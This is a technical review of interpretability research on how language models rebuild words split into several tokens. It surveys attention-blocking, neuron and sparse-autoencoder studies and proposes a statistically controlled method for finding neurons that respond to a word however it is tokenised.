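The most important omission is that Yang and colleagues report no comparison with some other direction. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), which introduced a method for testing whether a model uses a property, compares removing that property with removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal lowers performance as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property. Yang and colleagues also don't report the further check described in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with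 Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), in which the researcher puts the information back and looks at whether performance returns.

For words, a random direction would be too weak a comparison, because it is almost at right angles to any given residual stream vector and removing it changes almost nothing. The direction of another word would be better. Guha found that in some models even unrelated embeddings have a high average similarity. In those models, removing the direction of "gas" also removes some of what all word vectors share. If removing the direction of "table" from the vectors at the letters of "gas" did much less harm than removing the direction of "gas", the harm would be specific to the word.

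### Blocking attention between letters

Word recovery has to bring the letters together somehow. In words of two to six pieces, early attention does this, and Yang and colleagues tested whether the same holds for letters. For each canonical token, they blocked attention among its own letters. To give these links a weight of zero, they set the attention score A<sub>jk</sub>, with which position *j* attends to position *k*, to minus infinity:

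$$A_{jk}\leftarrow-\infty\quad\text{for all } j,k\in[s,e),$$

where the token's letters occupy the positions from *s* up to, but not including, *e*. The letters of " natural" could then read from "What is" but not from one another.

Blocking from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy substantially, and blocking from a later layer reduced it much less. This experiment has the same weakness as the removal of word directions, because blocking that starts early also affects all later layers. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they blocked attention among the letters only in the first five layers, then measured recovery throughout the network. Recovery scores fell in all three models and on all four question sets. The later layers could still have compensated for the loss, so this is good evidence that early attention among a word's letters contributes to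 recovery.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from preventing the model from joining letters into words. Yang and colleagues did not block an equal number of links to nearby letters of other words for comparison. Busigin and Pinter made such a comparison for two-piece words by testing two-word phrases. Some heads attend mainly to the preceding token, regardless of which word it belongs to. In text made of single letters, that token is usually part of the same word, so the block would disable those heads too. Taken literally, the formula also prevents each letter from attending to its own position, since *j* and *k* may be equal, and this could cause damage unrelated to joining letters.

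The block also leaves the letters of the next word able to attend to every letter of the blocked one, so the model could still assemble "natural" at the positions of "gas". The remaining recovery may come from a mix of this route, the later layers, and guesses based on context. These experiments examined the directions of words in the residual stream and the attention between positions, but not the MLP, so they do not show which neurons, if any, write the recovered word.

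### Recognising a word but continuing badly

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, do not continue the text normally even if they have rebuilt the words. Zheng and colleagues gave models at successive stages of training everyday requests split into single letters. They scored the spelling of each response by the share of its words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 scored no higher than 0.317. Asked for a recipe to serve to guests, one base model began "I aam glade tio hear". The response is badly misspelt but fits the request, which suggests that the model had understood at least some of it.

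Most of the improvement came with the first stage of instruction tuning. To find out which part of it was responsible, the researchers tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-1B in several ways and tested each result on single letters. Ordinary tuning gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model could still handle single letters when training covered the requests as well as the responses, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the usual chat format. The score fell to 0.07 when the response followed the request without any format, and to 0.18 when the researchers kept the chat format but used the first half of a text as the request and the second half as the response. To handle single letters, the model apparently has to learn that the response is a separate turn that need not imitate the style of the request.

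Zheng and colleagues suggest that base and tuned models can both interpret words split into single letters but treat them as misspelt. A base model then continues in the same misspelt style, while a tuned model responds in normal English. The researchers tested both parts of this explanation on 500 common words with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a word given in single letters | 90.8% | 92.0% |
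| Pick the misspelt word from a pair | 48.2% | 55.8% |

The second task paired a correctly spelt word split into single letters, such as "farmer", with a misspelt word in ordinary tokens, such as "farme". The base model did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The tuned model did slightly better, by more than chance would normally produce if each of the 500 words supplied one question.

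In the repetition task, the base model identifies the word almost as well as the tuned one, so a failure to read the letters does not explain its poor continuations. The task is weaker evidence about meaning, because a model could copy a word's spelling without representing its meaning. Asking for the word's opposite, for example, would test this better. The low scores in the second task are consistent with the idea that the model treats both words as misspelt, but they could also arise if the model is bad at spotting misspellings in general. Zheng and colleagues give no score for the same pairs with both words in ordinary tokens.

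If their explanation is right, when a word arrives in letters, the residual stream encodes both which word it is and that its form is unusual. The vector for a spelled-out "farmer" could then share the word's direction with the one-token form but differ as a whole, and a base model's output would depend on that difference. A neuron that reads only the word's direction could respond equally to both forms, while another could respond only to the sign of a misspelling. Yang and colleagues report detailed results for three models, all instruction-tuned, so it remains untested whether base models recover words from letters to the same degree.

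## Whether single neurons represent a word however it is split

In a list of open research problems, Neel Nanda suggested looking for neurons that handle words such as "Claire", which some vocabularies split into "Cl|aire" when it has no space before it. He expected models to learn to recognise the split form and create a direction similar to the embedding of " Claire". No published study appears to have searched for these neurons, so the evidence comes from research on related questions.

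A split-token neuron should activate at "aire" when it follows "Cl", but not when it follows other pieces. It should stay inactive when " Claire" is one token, because the embedding already supplies the direction that the neuron would write. The neuron is therefore not invariant itself, but one in a later layer could respond equally to both forms by reading the direction they share. A model could also work without split-token neurons if many neurons wrote the shared direction together.

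### Neurons that activate on the last piece of a word

The closest match to Nanda's description is in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), where Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic found many early-layer neurons that respond to words split into several tokens. One activates on "ing" in "Trend|ing". Kamoda and colleagues cite another of the paper's examples, "Libert|arian". The Anthropic researchers found these neurons by reading text that strongly activated them, and they describe this exploration as neither rigorous nor systematic.

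They had also changed their models to make neurons easier to interpret. An ordinary activation function treats each neuron separately, but a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the input to neuron *i*, and the sum runs over all neurons in the layer. In a layer of four neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the others have 0, its activation is about 3.8. If all four have an input of 2, the input vector still has length 4, but each activation is only 0.5 and the output vector has length 1. SoLU therefore favours features that sit on one neuron over features spread across several.

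To measure the effect, evaluators spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible single explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%. The difference seemed largest in the early layers, where the researchers had made almost no progress with ordinary models. The "Trending" neuron may therefore exist because of SoLU, and a model such as Llama 2 might spread the same function over many neurons.

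Even SoLU does not force every feature onto a single neuron. Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. This step also enlarges features that SoLU has shrunk, so a feature spread over many neurons can still affect the output. The researchers interpreted activations from before the normalisation, where such features are easy to miss. If the models represented most split words across many neurons, the search would have found only the minority represented by single neurons.

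An activation on "Trend|ing" also does not show how the neuron responds when the word is one token. If the neuron stayed inactive and its output pointed towards the one-token form, it would be a split-token neuron. If it activated equally on both forms, it would be invariant, at least for these two. Lists of the examples with the highest activations cannot settle this. For example, if the activation were 5 for the split form and 4 for the one-token form, the top 20 examples could all contain the split form. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about such lists, because a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations may have others at low ones.

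A neuron that activates inside a split word may also be helping the model produce the word rather than recognise it. In the last layer of one model, the researchers found a neuron that activates on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, as in "st|rag|glers". Another activates on "n" and promotes "app", the next piece of "n|app|ies". These neurons respond to a piece of a word that the model is still producing, so their activations are not evidence that they represent the complete word.

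Models without SoLU also contain detectors for token sequences. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large, varied collection of text. Many of the others responded to particular tokens or short sequences. Their outputs promoted likely next tokens and also removed information about the tokens that had activated them.

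This removal could help to rebuild a split word. Once the model has recognised "Claire", it no longer needs "aire" as a separate piece, and the probes that Feucht and colleagues trained did become less accurate at identifying such pieces. Suppose a neuron writes the direction of " Claire" minus that of "aire", and the two directions have equal length and are at right angles. The neuron would work well as a split-token neuron, but its output direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to the embedding of " Claire", so a search that required a near-perfect match would reject it.

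### Neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases

A neuron that picks out one word perfectly in a small test may still respond to many others in ordinary text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, using seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They mention split words as a motivation, because "Harvard" is one token after a space but two, "Har|vard", without one. But their experiments used 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart.

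The researchers looked for relevant neurons by training sparse probes, which are linear probes that use at most *k* neurons. When *k* = 1, the probe classifies the input from a single neuron's activation, so the best probe identifies the neuron that best separates the two classes.

For each phrase, the researchers planned to use 2,000 short texts ending in that phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. A neuron that responds to every "security" would therefore fail the test for "social security". They also left out phrases in which either word made the other easy to guess. They read the activations at the last token, where the whole phrase is first available to the model.

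For each phrase, the researchers found many single neurons that separated the classes almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Neuron 111 in Layer 1 of the smallest model, for instance, activates for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers ran 10 billion tokens of training text through the model, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only that list would think the neuron detects one German word fragment, and the label "Trending" could be wrong in the same way.

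A neuron can look much better in the test than in ordinary text because the phrase is far more common in the test. Suppose a neuron activates for 99% of the texts that contain a phrase and 1% of those that do not. In a test with 2,000 texts that contain the phrase and 8,000 that do not, about 96% of the neuron's activations are for the phrase. If the phrase accounts for only one in 100,000 positions in ordinary text, and the neuron still activates for 1% of the other positions, only about 0.1% of its activations are for the phrase.

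Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from the same layer that represent "social security" as a group but not individually. Each neuron usually activates more for the phrase than for either word alone, but also activates for unrelated inputs, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations is much more specific, and it separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

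The neurons also appear at a plausible depth. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP cannot respond to the preceding token. The MLP in Layer 1 is the first that can respond to a pair of tokens. The researchers show example neurons from Layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B for all 21 phrases. In the same model, patching at Layer 3 transfers most of a two-token word.

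### How a few neurons can represent many words

Gurnee and colleagues explain these results by superposition. A language has far more words and phrases than a layer has neurons, so most have to share neurons. Sharing usually causes confusion, because a neuron's activation does not show which of its meanings is present. This affects word recognition less than most tasks, because only one sequence of a given length can end at any position, so "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end at the same token.

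An idealised example shows how much this helps. Each layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons. Suppose each word activates exactly three of them, and any two words have at most one neuron in common. There are

$$\frac{2048\times2047}{2}=2{,}096{,}128$$

pairs of neurons. Each word uses up three pairs, which leaves room for almost 700,000 words. When a word is present, its own three neurons add up to 3, and the sum for any other word is at most 1. Each neuron, meanwhile, takes part in about 1,000 words, so its activation alone identifies none of them.

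The scheme would fail if several words could be present at once. Three other words might each activate one of the three neurons for "Claire", and the sum would then be 3 even though the name was absent. A model may therefore do better to give separate neurons to features that often occur together. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem dedicated to one property of a whole text, such as being in French. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the error on other languages. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the error on French text by only 0.2%.

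The weights are further evidence of sharing. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, so they stay inactive for a partial match but respond strongly to a full one, as the argument requires. This evidence is indirect, because other kinds of neuron could have similar weights.

The researchers also compared real neurons with random mixtures of them, the same kind of control as in the later study of universal neurons. They trained a separate probe on each neuron and each mixture, and the 50 best neurons did better than the 50 best mixtures. Usually between one and five neurons stood out for a phrase, followed by many weaker ones. Individual neurons therefore contain more information about a phrase than random mixtures do, although they do not represent it alone.

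This arrangement would make split-token neurons hard to find from their output directions. Suppose a neuron takes part in 100 words and writes the sum of their directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Its output direction then has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each word. Suppose three such neurons activate equally for "Cl|aire", with the name as the only word they have in common. Their combined output contains the direction of " Claire" three times and each of 297 other directions once, so its similarity to " Claire" is

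$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+297}}\approx0.17.$$

" Claire" still ranks first, because its dot product with the combined output is 3 and no other word's is above 1. A test that ranks words, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used, would therefore retrieve the name, but a search for a single neuron that writes " Claire" would miss all three neurons.

The sparse-probing experiments do not test invariance, because a phrase such as "social security" has no one-token form in these models to compare with the split form. Busigin and Pinter used words that have a one-token form, but they copied the output of whole MLP layers rather than of single neurons. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by training sparse probes on a split word such as "Cl|aire" and testing the selected neurons on the single token " Claire".

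### Learned features for the name "Claire"

If a word's representation is spread over several neurons, it may be easier to find as a direction. A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without being told what they should represent. It learns a large dictionary of directions d<sub>i</sub> and approximates each stream vector *x* as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

The f<sub>i</sub> are the feature activations, and training keeps most of them at zero. If one feature activated for every form of "Claire", its direction would be invariant, but this would not show that any single neuron was invariant.

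Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, lists two for this name in GPT-2 Small. Joseph Bloom trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, with 24,576 features per layer. The quotation marks in the table show which tokens begin with a space.

| | Input to Layer 1 | Input to Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature number | 1835 | 1506 |
| Tokens that activate it | 0.007% | 0.032% |
| Tokens it promotes most | " Claire" 1.19, "mont" 0.94, " Clare" 0.93 | "ojure" 0.84, "oqu" 0.80, "avier" 0.80 |

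The feature descriptions, which language models wrote, refer to people named Claire or mentions of the name. They do not distinguish " Claire" from "Cl|aire", so they do not show whether a feature responds to both. The promoted tokens do not show this either, because they do not indicate what activates a feature.

GPT-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so a direction that strongly promotes " Claire" probably resembles the embedding of " Claire". The Layer 1 feature may therefore be little more than the embedding of that single token. By that point, GPT-2 has had only one layer to combine "Cl" with "aire", and the larger GPT-2 models need several more layers to do so.

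The ten tokens that the Layer 5 feature promotes most do not include " Claire", but three of them complete other words that begin with "Cl": "ojure" gives "Clojure", "ients" gives "Clients" and "arks" gives "Clarks". The feature may therefore be connected to the first piece of the split name. This is only a guess, since other tokens on the list, such as " Daly" and " Barton", do not fit the pattern.

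The later feature also activates more than four times as often. Neuronpedia's percentages, measured over 3.1 million tokens, amount to about 220 activations at Layer 1 and 1,000 at Layer 5. The later feature may activate more often because it covers additional forms of the name, but it could equally be responding to words that follow the name or to something unrelated. Running the model on the same sentence with " Claire" and with " Cl|aire" would distinguish these explanations.

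### Neurons that respond to misspelt words

Researchers can also use typing errors to look for neurons that deal with unusual tokenisations. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept the definitions that the model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word. For example, they changed "young" to "youneg", which the tokeniser splits into "you|neg".

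A neuron that responds to "you|neg" may be responding to the error or just to the split. To separate the two, the researchers also gave the model the correct spelling with the same number of tokens, as in "y|oung". They averaged each neuron's activation over the pieces of the altered word and the position just before the answer, then scored it by

$$\Delta=s_{\text{typo}}-\max\left(s_{\text{clean}},\,s_{\text{split}}\right),$$

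where the three terms are its average activations on misspelt, ordinary and split input. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

This score deliberately excludes the neurons that matter most for invariance. The table gives invented activations for three neurons.

| Neuron responds to | Ordinary | Split | Misspelt | Typo score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings only | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
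| Any word in pieces | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The word in every form | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

One could also use the recordings to find neurons that respond to splitting, by subtracting the ordinary activation from the split one. But the researchers averaged the activations over many words. A neuron that had an activation of 2 for one of 100 words and 0 for the rest would average only 0.02. The method is therefore suited to finding neurons that respond to errors or splits in general, and would probably miss a neuron for "Claire".

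It is also doubtful that typo neurons specialise in typos, because removing them lowers accuracy on correct text at least as much as on misspelt text. When Tsuji and colleagues set them to zero in the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on correct ones. In the 9-billion-parameter version, it fell by 3 points on misspelt definitions and 7 on correct ones, and in the 27-billion-parameter version it fell by 4 points on both. The typo neurons do matter, since removing the same number of random neurons never changed accuracy by more than 3 points.

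The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss on correct text, because the researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly. Any disturbance could only lower that score of 100%, whereas on misspelt input it could also turn some wrong answers into right ones. The researchers suggest that typo neurons also process general features of grammar or word form. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disrupts.

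Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 all have many typo neurons in the middle layers. Gemma 2 also has many in the early layers, where detokenisation takes place, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many near the end. A neuron that late in the network is unlikely to help join the pieces of a word, though it could still correct their effect on the next prediction.

### Whether neurons are a useful unit

The evidence for superposition persuaded many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. They compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of autoencoder features, where a circuit is a small set of components that accounts for a behaviour.

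Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let *m* be the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verbs. The researchers kept the neurons in a circuit *C* active, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and calculated the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

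Here *M* is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. The reverse test replaced only the circuit's neurons. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal result in both tests, and was about as small as the circuits of autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons were less favourable to neurons partly because they used the MLP layer's output, whose individual values do not correspond to neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed most of the remaining gap.

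The researchers also asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by changing the activation of one neuron in Layer 23. For the question about Dallas, they identified 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 of them into groups by their automatically generated descriptions.

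Some of these descriptions hint at invariance. The groups for "capital" and "state" each include an early-layer neuron described as responding to the word in several languages. Translations are different tokens, so such a neuron would group several forms of a word. Other descriptions suggest that neurons combine different words. The group for Dallas includes a first-layer neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the group that promotes "Austin" includes one linked to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues did not compare different tokenisations of the same word, so these examples show only that a neuron can respond to several tokens with related meanings or sounds.

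Their results are compatible with superposition, because a circuit can be small for one task even if each of its neurons has many other uses. The three neurons for "social security" would make a very small circuit for that phrase, although each also responds to unrelated phrases. The size of a circuit depends on how many neurons matter for a particular behaviour, whereas invariance and specificity depend on how each neuron responds to other inputs.

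Newer, larger models also have neurons with several meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a method that breaks a neuron's weights into groups of related vocabulary entries. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the input weights of neuron 9005 in Layer 18 include separate groups for time expressions, negation and programming terms for graphical interfaces. To check each group, the researchers had another language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not, then compared the neuron's peak activations on the two sets. This single example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

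Neurons may also work in groups at the end of the network. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ranked neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models by how much removing each one changed the prediction of rare tokens. About 1% had an unusually large influence, and their activations varied together more than those of randomly chosen neurons. In Pythia 2.8B, describing 95% of the variation in the group's activations took 72% as many independent patterns as there were neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons. The study tested how neurons affect token prediction, not whether they recognise split words, so it is only an analogy for the groups that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers.

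Together, the results make small groups of shared neurons more likely than one dedicated neuron per word. Very common words could be exceptions, because recognising them helps a model more than recognising rare ones, and in small artificial networks the most important features sometimes get their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues caution that this pattern is less clear for features that are either present or absent, as words are, because such features can share neurons with little interference.

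## How to find a tokenisation-invariant neuron and test it

To find a neuron that responds to "Claire" however the tokeniser splits the name, researchers could rely mostly on word sets, matched controls, ablation and patching, which all come from published experiments. Combining them for this purpose is a new proposal, as are the invariance ratio, the concentration count and the matching of comparison neurons by activation. Nobody has yet tried these proposals on a model.

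### Building the word set

The search needs words that are single tokens but can also be split into smaller tokens in the vocabulary. Busigin and Pinter took candidates from three public lists of common English words and, for each model, kept the words that its tokeniser stores as one token. Kaplan and colleagues used words of more than three characters from Wikipedia.

For "Claire", the set should contain the one-token form " Claire", the natural split "Cl|aire", and forced splits such as " Cl|aire" and " Cla|ire", if the vocabulary has these pieces. The natural split also differs from " Claire" in having no leading space. The split " Cla|ire" is especially useful because it ends in a different piece, so a neuron that only detects "aire" won't fire on it.

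The model has to receive token IDs instead of text, because a tokeniser would merge " Cl|aire" back into " Claire". Decoding the IDs should return the intended text, and printing the tokens one by one should show the intended boundaries. These two checks catch most mistakes. Splits that separate only the leading space from the word need their own group, because their last token contains the whole word.

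Some splits are harder for the model than others. Wolf and colleagues tested how seven properties relate to a model's sensitivity to a single split. The three that mattered most were the original token's frequency, its length and the position of the cut, but none explained more than 2.5% of the variation. Matching words on such properties is sensible, but it can't replace using canonicity to check that the model rebuilds the word. If canonicity is low, as for " show|n", the shared direction may be missing from the stream, and a neuron's failure to respond is weak evidence that it isn't tokenisation-invariant.

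### Recording the activations

The researcher records every MLP neuron's activation at the word's last token. In models such as Llama, this activation includes the multiplication by the neuron's second input. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, or 352,256 neurons. At two bytes per activation, each input takes up about 0.7 megabytes, so 10,000 inputs take up only about 7 gigabytes.

Every form of the word should appear in the same contexts, and these contexts should vary in length. A split word takes up at least one more position than the one-token form, so its last piece comes later in the text. Some neurons track position, and if the contexts were all the same length, such a neuron could seem to respond to the split.

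### Scoring invariance and selectivity

Let ā(v) be a neuron's average activation for form *v* of the word, over all contexts. The invariance ratio is

$$I=\frac{\min_v \bar a(v)}{\max_v \bar a(v)}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the neuron responds equally to every form and 0 if some form leaves it inactive. It is meaningless for a neuron that is inactive on every form, so the highest average should also exceed some minimum, such as the neuron's 99th percentile on ordinary text. In Llama, activations can be strongly negative. An activation of −2 with output direction *w* has the same effect as an activation of 2 with direction −*w*, so if all the averages are negative, the researcher can reverse their signs. If some are positive and others negative, the neuron pushes the residual stream in opposite directions for different forms, and its invariance should count as 0.

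Selectivity measures how well the neuron separates the word from other strings. For a small example, the F1 score is convenient:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

*TP* is the number of forms of the word that activate the neuron, *FP* is the number of other strings that activate it, and *FN* is the number of forms that do not. The activations in the table are invented, and a string counts as activating a neuron if it produces at least half of that neuron's highest activation.

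| Input | Invariant neuron | Split-token neuron | "aire" neuron | First-name neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Claire" | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| "Cl" + "aire" | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| " Cl" + "aire" | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| " Cla" + "ire" | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| " Bl" + "aire" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| " million" + "aire" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| " Cl" + "ients" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
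| " Emma" | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| **Invariance, all four forms** | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| **Invariance, three splits** | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| **Selectivity (F1)** | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The "aire" neuron would have a perfect invariance of 1 if the word set contained only the two splits that end in "aire". Including the one-token form and " Cla|ire" shows that it is not invariant. The first-name neuron is as invariant as the real target over all four forms, and only its response to other names distinguishes it from the target. The split-token neuron has an invariance of 0 over all four forms, as it should, because it is inactive when the name is one token. Its high ratio over the three splits distinguishes it from the "aire" neuron.

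A real search needs a selectivity score that works on ordinary text, where any one name is rare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for how well a description fits a neuron. It took neurons with suitable descriptions and made the descriptions worse, either by deleting half of the positive labels at random or by adding as many wrong ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five did so consistently: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap between label and activation, and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of a neuron's activations that fall on the word, and recall is the share of the word's occurrences that activate the neuron. The curve plots one against the other at every possible threshold.

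The popular AUC score failed because it doesn't account for how rare a word is. It is the probability that a random occurrence of the word activates the neuron more than a random other position does. A neuron can therefore score 0.99 even if 1% of other positions activate it more than the word does. For a rare name, those positions far outnumber occurrences of the name.

The area under the precision–recall curve is therefore a better choice. But pooling all forms of the word would let the most common one dominate the score, as it did in the variance-reduction test. The researcher can avoid this by scoring each form separately against the same ordinary text and taking the lowest score.

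### The interpretability illusion

A quicker way to judge a neuron is to read the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked at the ten that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or case. Each list alone would suggest a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

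Two annotators, who were not told which sentences were top sentences and which were random, both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were not just imagined. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns in 27 of 33 cases, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a more natural unit than any other direction. The "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector. MLP neurons might give better results.

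Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the shape of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and nearby sentences in that region tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore often share a topic, whatever the direction represents. The invented "aire" neuron could likewise look like a detector of "Claire" in a collection of letters and of "millionaire" in a collection of business news.

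Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, later found a similar problem in sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. A Layer 29 feature automatically labelled "references to coffee" also activated on "coff" in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" likewise activated on "mor" in other words. At "coff", though, the model has not yet processed the rest of the word, so "coffee" may be a reasonable prediction. This is another reason to measure at the last piece.

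The label did hold for another coffee feature, in Layer 18, which responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese and produced the expected changes in the output. But it is impossible to tell a good label from one that is too broad using the top examples alone. When Oikarinen and colleagues added wrong labels to a correct description, the score based only on the highest activations never fell. If every top example were "Claire", the descriptions "Claire", "a first name" and "ends in *aire*" would all fit perfectly.

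### Controls for pieces, contexts and chance

The most important control is other words with the same last piece, which rule out a neuron that responds to "aire" alone. Words with the same first piece, such as "Clients", rule out a neuron that responds only to "Cl" carried over by attention. Busigin and Pinter's paired words include both kinds of control. A neuron that passes both could still respond to "Claire" by simply adding the signals from the two pieces. Measuring its non-linear excess, as the Google DeepMind team did for athletes' names, shows whether it computes a logical AND.

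*Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) used a stricter form of this control in GPT-2. To find single directions that represent a property, such as whether a token has occurred before in the text, Kearney chose 5,000 examples with the property and 5,000 without it, and matched their tokens and positions where possible. The embeddings alone should therefore contain no useful information, and the best direction scored only 50% or 51% on them. At the input to the second layer's MLP, the best neuron's input direction scored 94%. For split words, the corresponding check is that no neuron should separate "Cl|aire" from "Bl|aire" before attention has brought information from earlier tokens to "aire".

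Choosing a neuron and evaluating it also require separate data. Kearney set each direction's threshold on half of the examples and compared the directions on the other half, which slightly inflates the best direction's score. Even if none of 4,096 directions were related to the property, the best would score between 52% and 53% on 5,000 test examples by chance. Evaluating the chosen neuron on a third set of examples removes this bias.

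Busigin and Pinter took similar precautions when they looked for a direction that predicts whether Llama 2 will rebuild a split word. They computed the direction by subtracting the average Layer 2 vector of poorly rebuilt splits from that of well-rebuilt ones. They kept all splits of a word in the same group, so they never tested the direction on a word used to fit it. It ranked a well-rebuilt split above a poorly rebuilt one 94% of the time, compared with 49% to 52% when the labels were shuffled, as expected by chance. Although they fitted the direction on words without context, it still reached 91% on new words in Wikipedia sentences.

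For a neuron that detects only "Claire", new words can serve only as negative examples. The researcher could instead hold out one way of splitting the name, choosing the neuron with "Cl|aire" and testing it on " Cla|ire" in new sentences. A broader claim, such as that most common names have a neuron of this kind, requires held-out words.

### Searching 352,256 neurons at once

A search this large will produce neurons that seem to respond to the word only by chance. If the activations of every neuron in Llama 2 7B were unrelated to the word, a test at the usual 5% level would select about 17,600 of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon seemed to show brain activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that claims about a model's internals need the same statistical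 care.

The table of invented activations has four forms of "Claire" and four other strings. A neuron that responds in random order has a 1 in 70 chance of ranking all four forms above all four other strings, because there are 70 ways to choose four strings out of eight. Across 352,256 neurons, that gives about 5,000 false discoveries. With *c* control strings, the expected number is

$$\frac{352{,}256}{\binom{c+4}{4}},$$

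which is 33 for 20 controls and 0.08 for 100. A word has few forms but there are plenty of other strings, so adding controls is the easiest remedy. More contexts for the same eight strings would help much less, because each string ends in the same piece every time. The calculation treats the order of the strings as random, so it does not cover systematic errors. No number of unrelated controls would expose an "aire" neuron as reliably as one "Blaire".

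The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of neurons, so each neuron needs a p-value below about 0.00000014. A less strict method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used this method to test 81 neurons and other directions in four models, and 68 passed with a limit of 5%. The paper chose its candidates from the weights alone, which also keeps the number of comparisons small. For split words, selecting neurons this way could miss those whose output direction is shared among many words.

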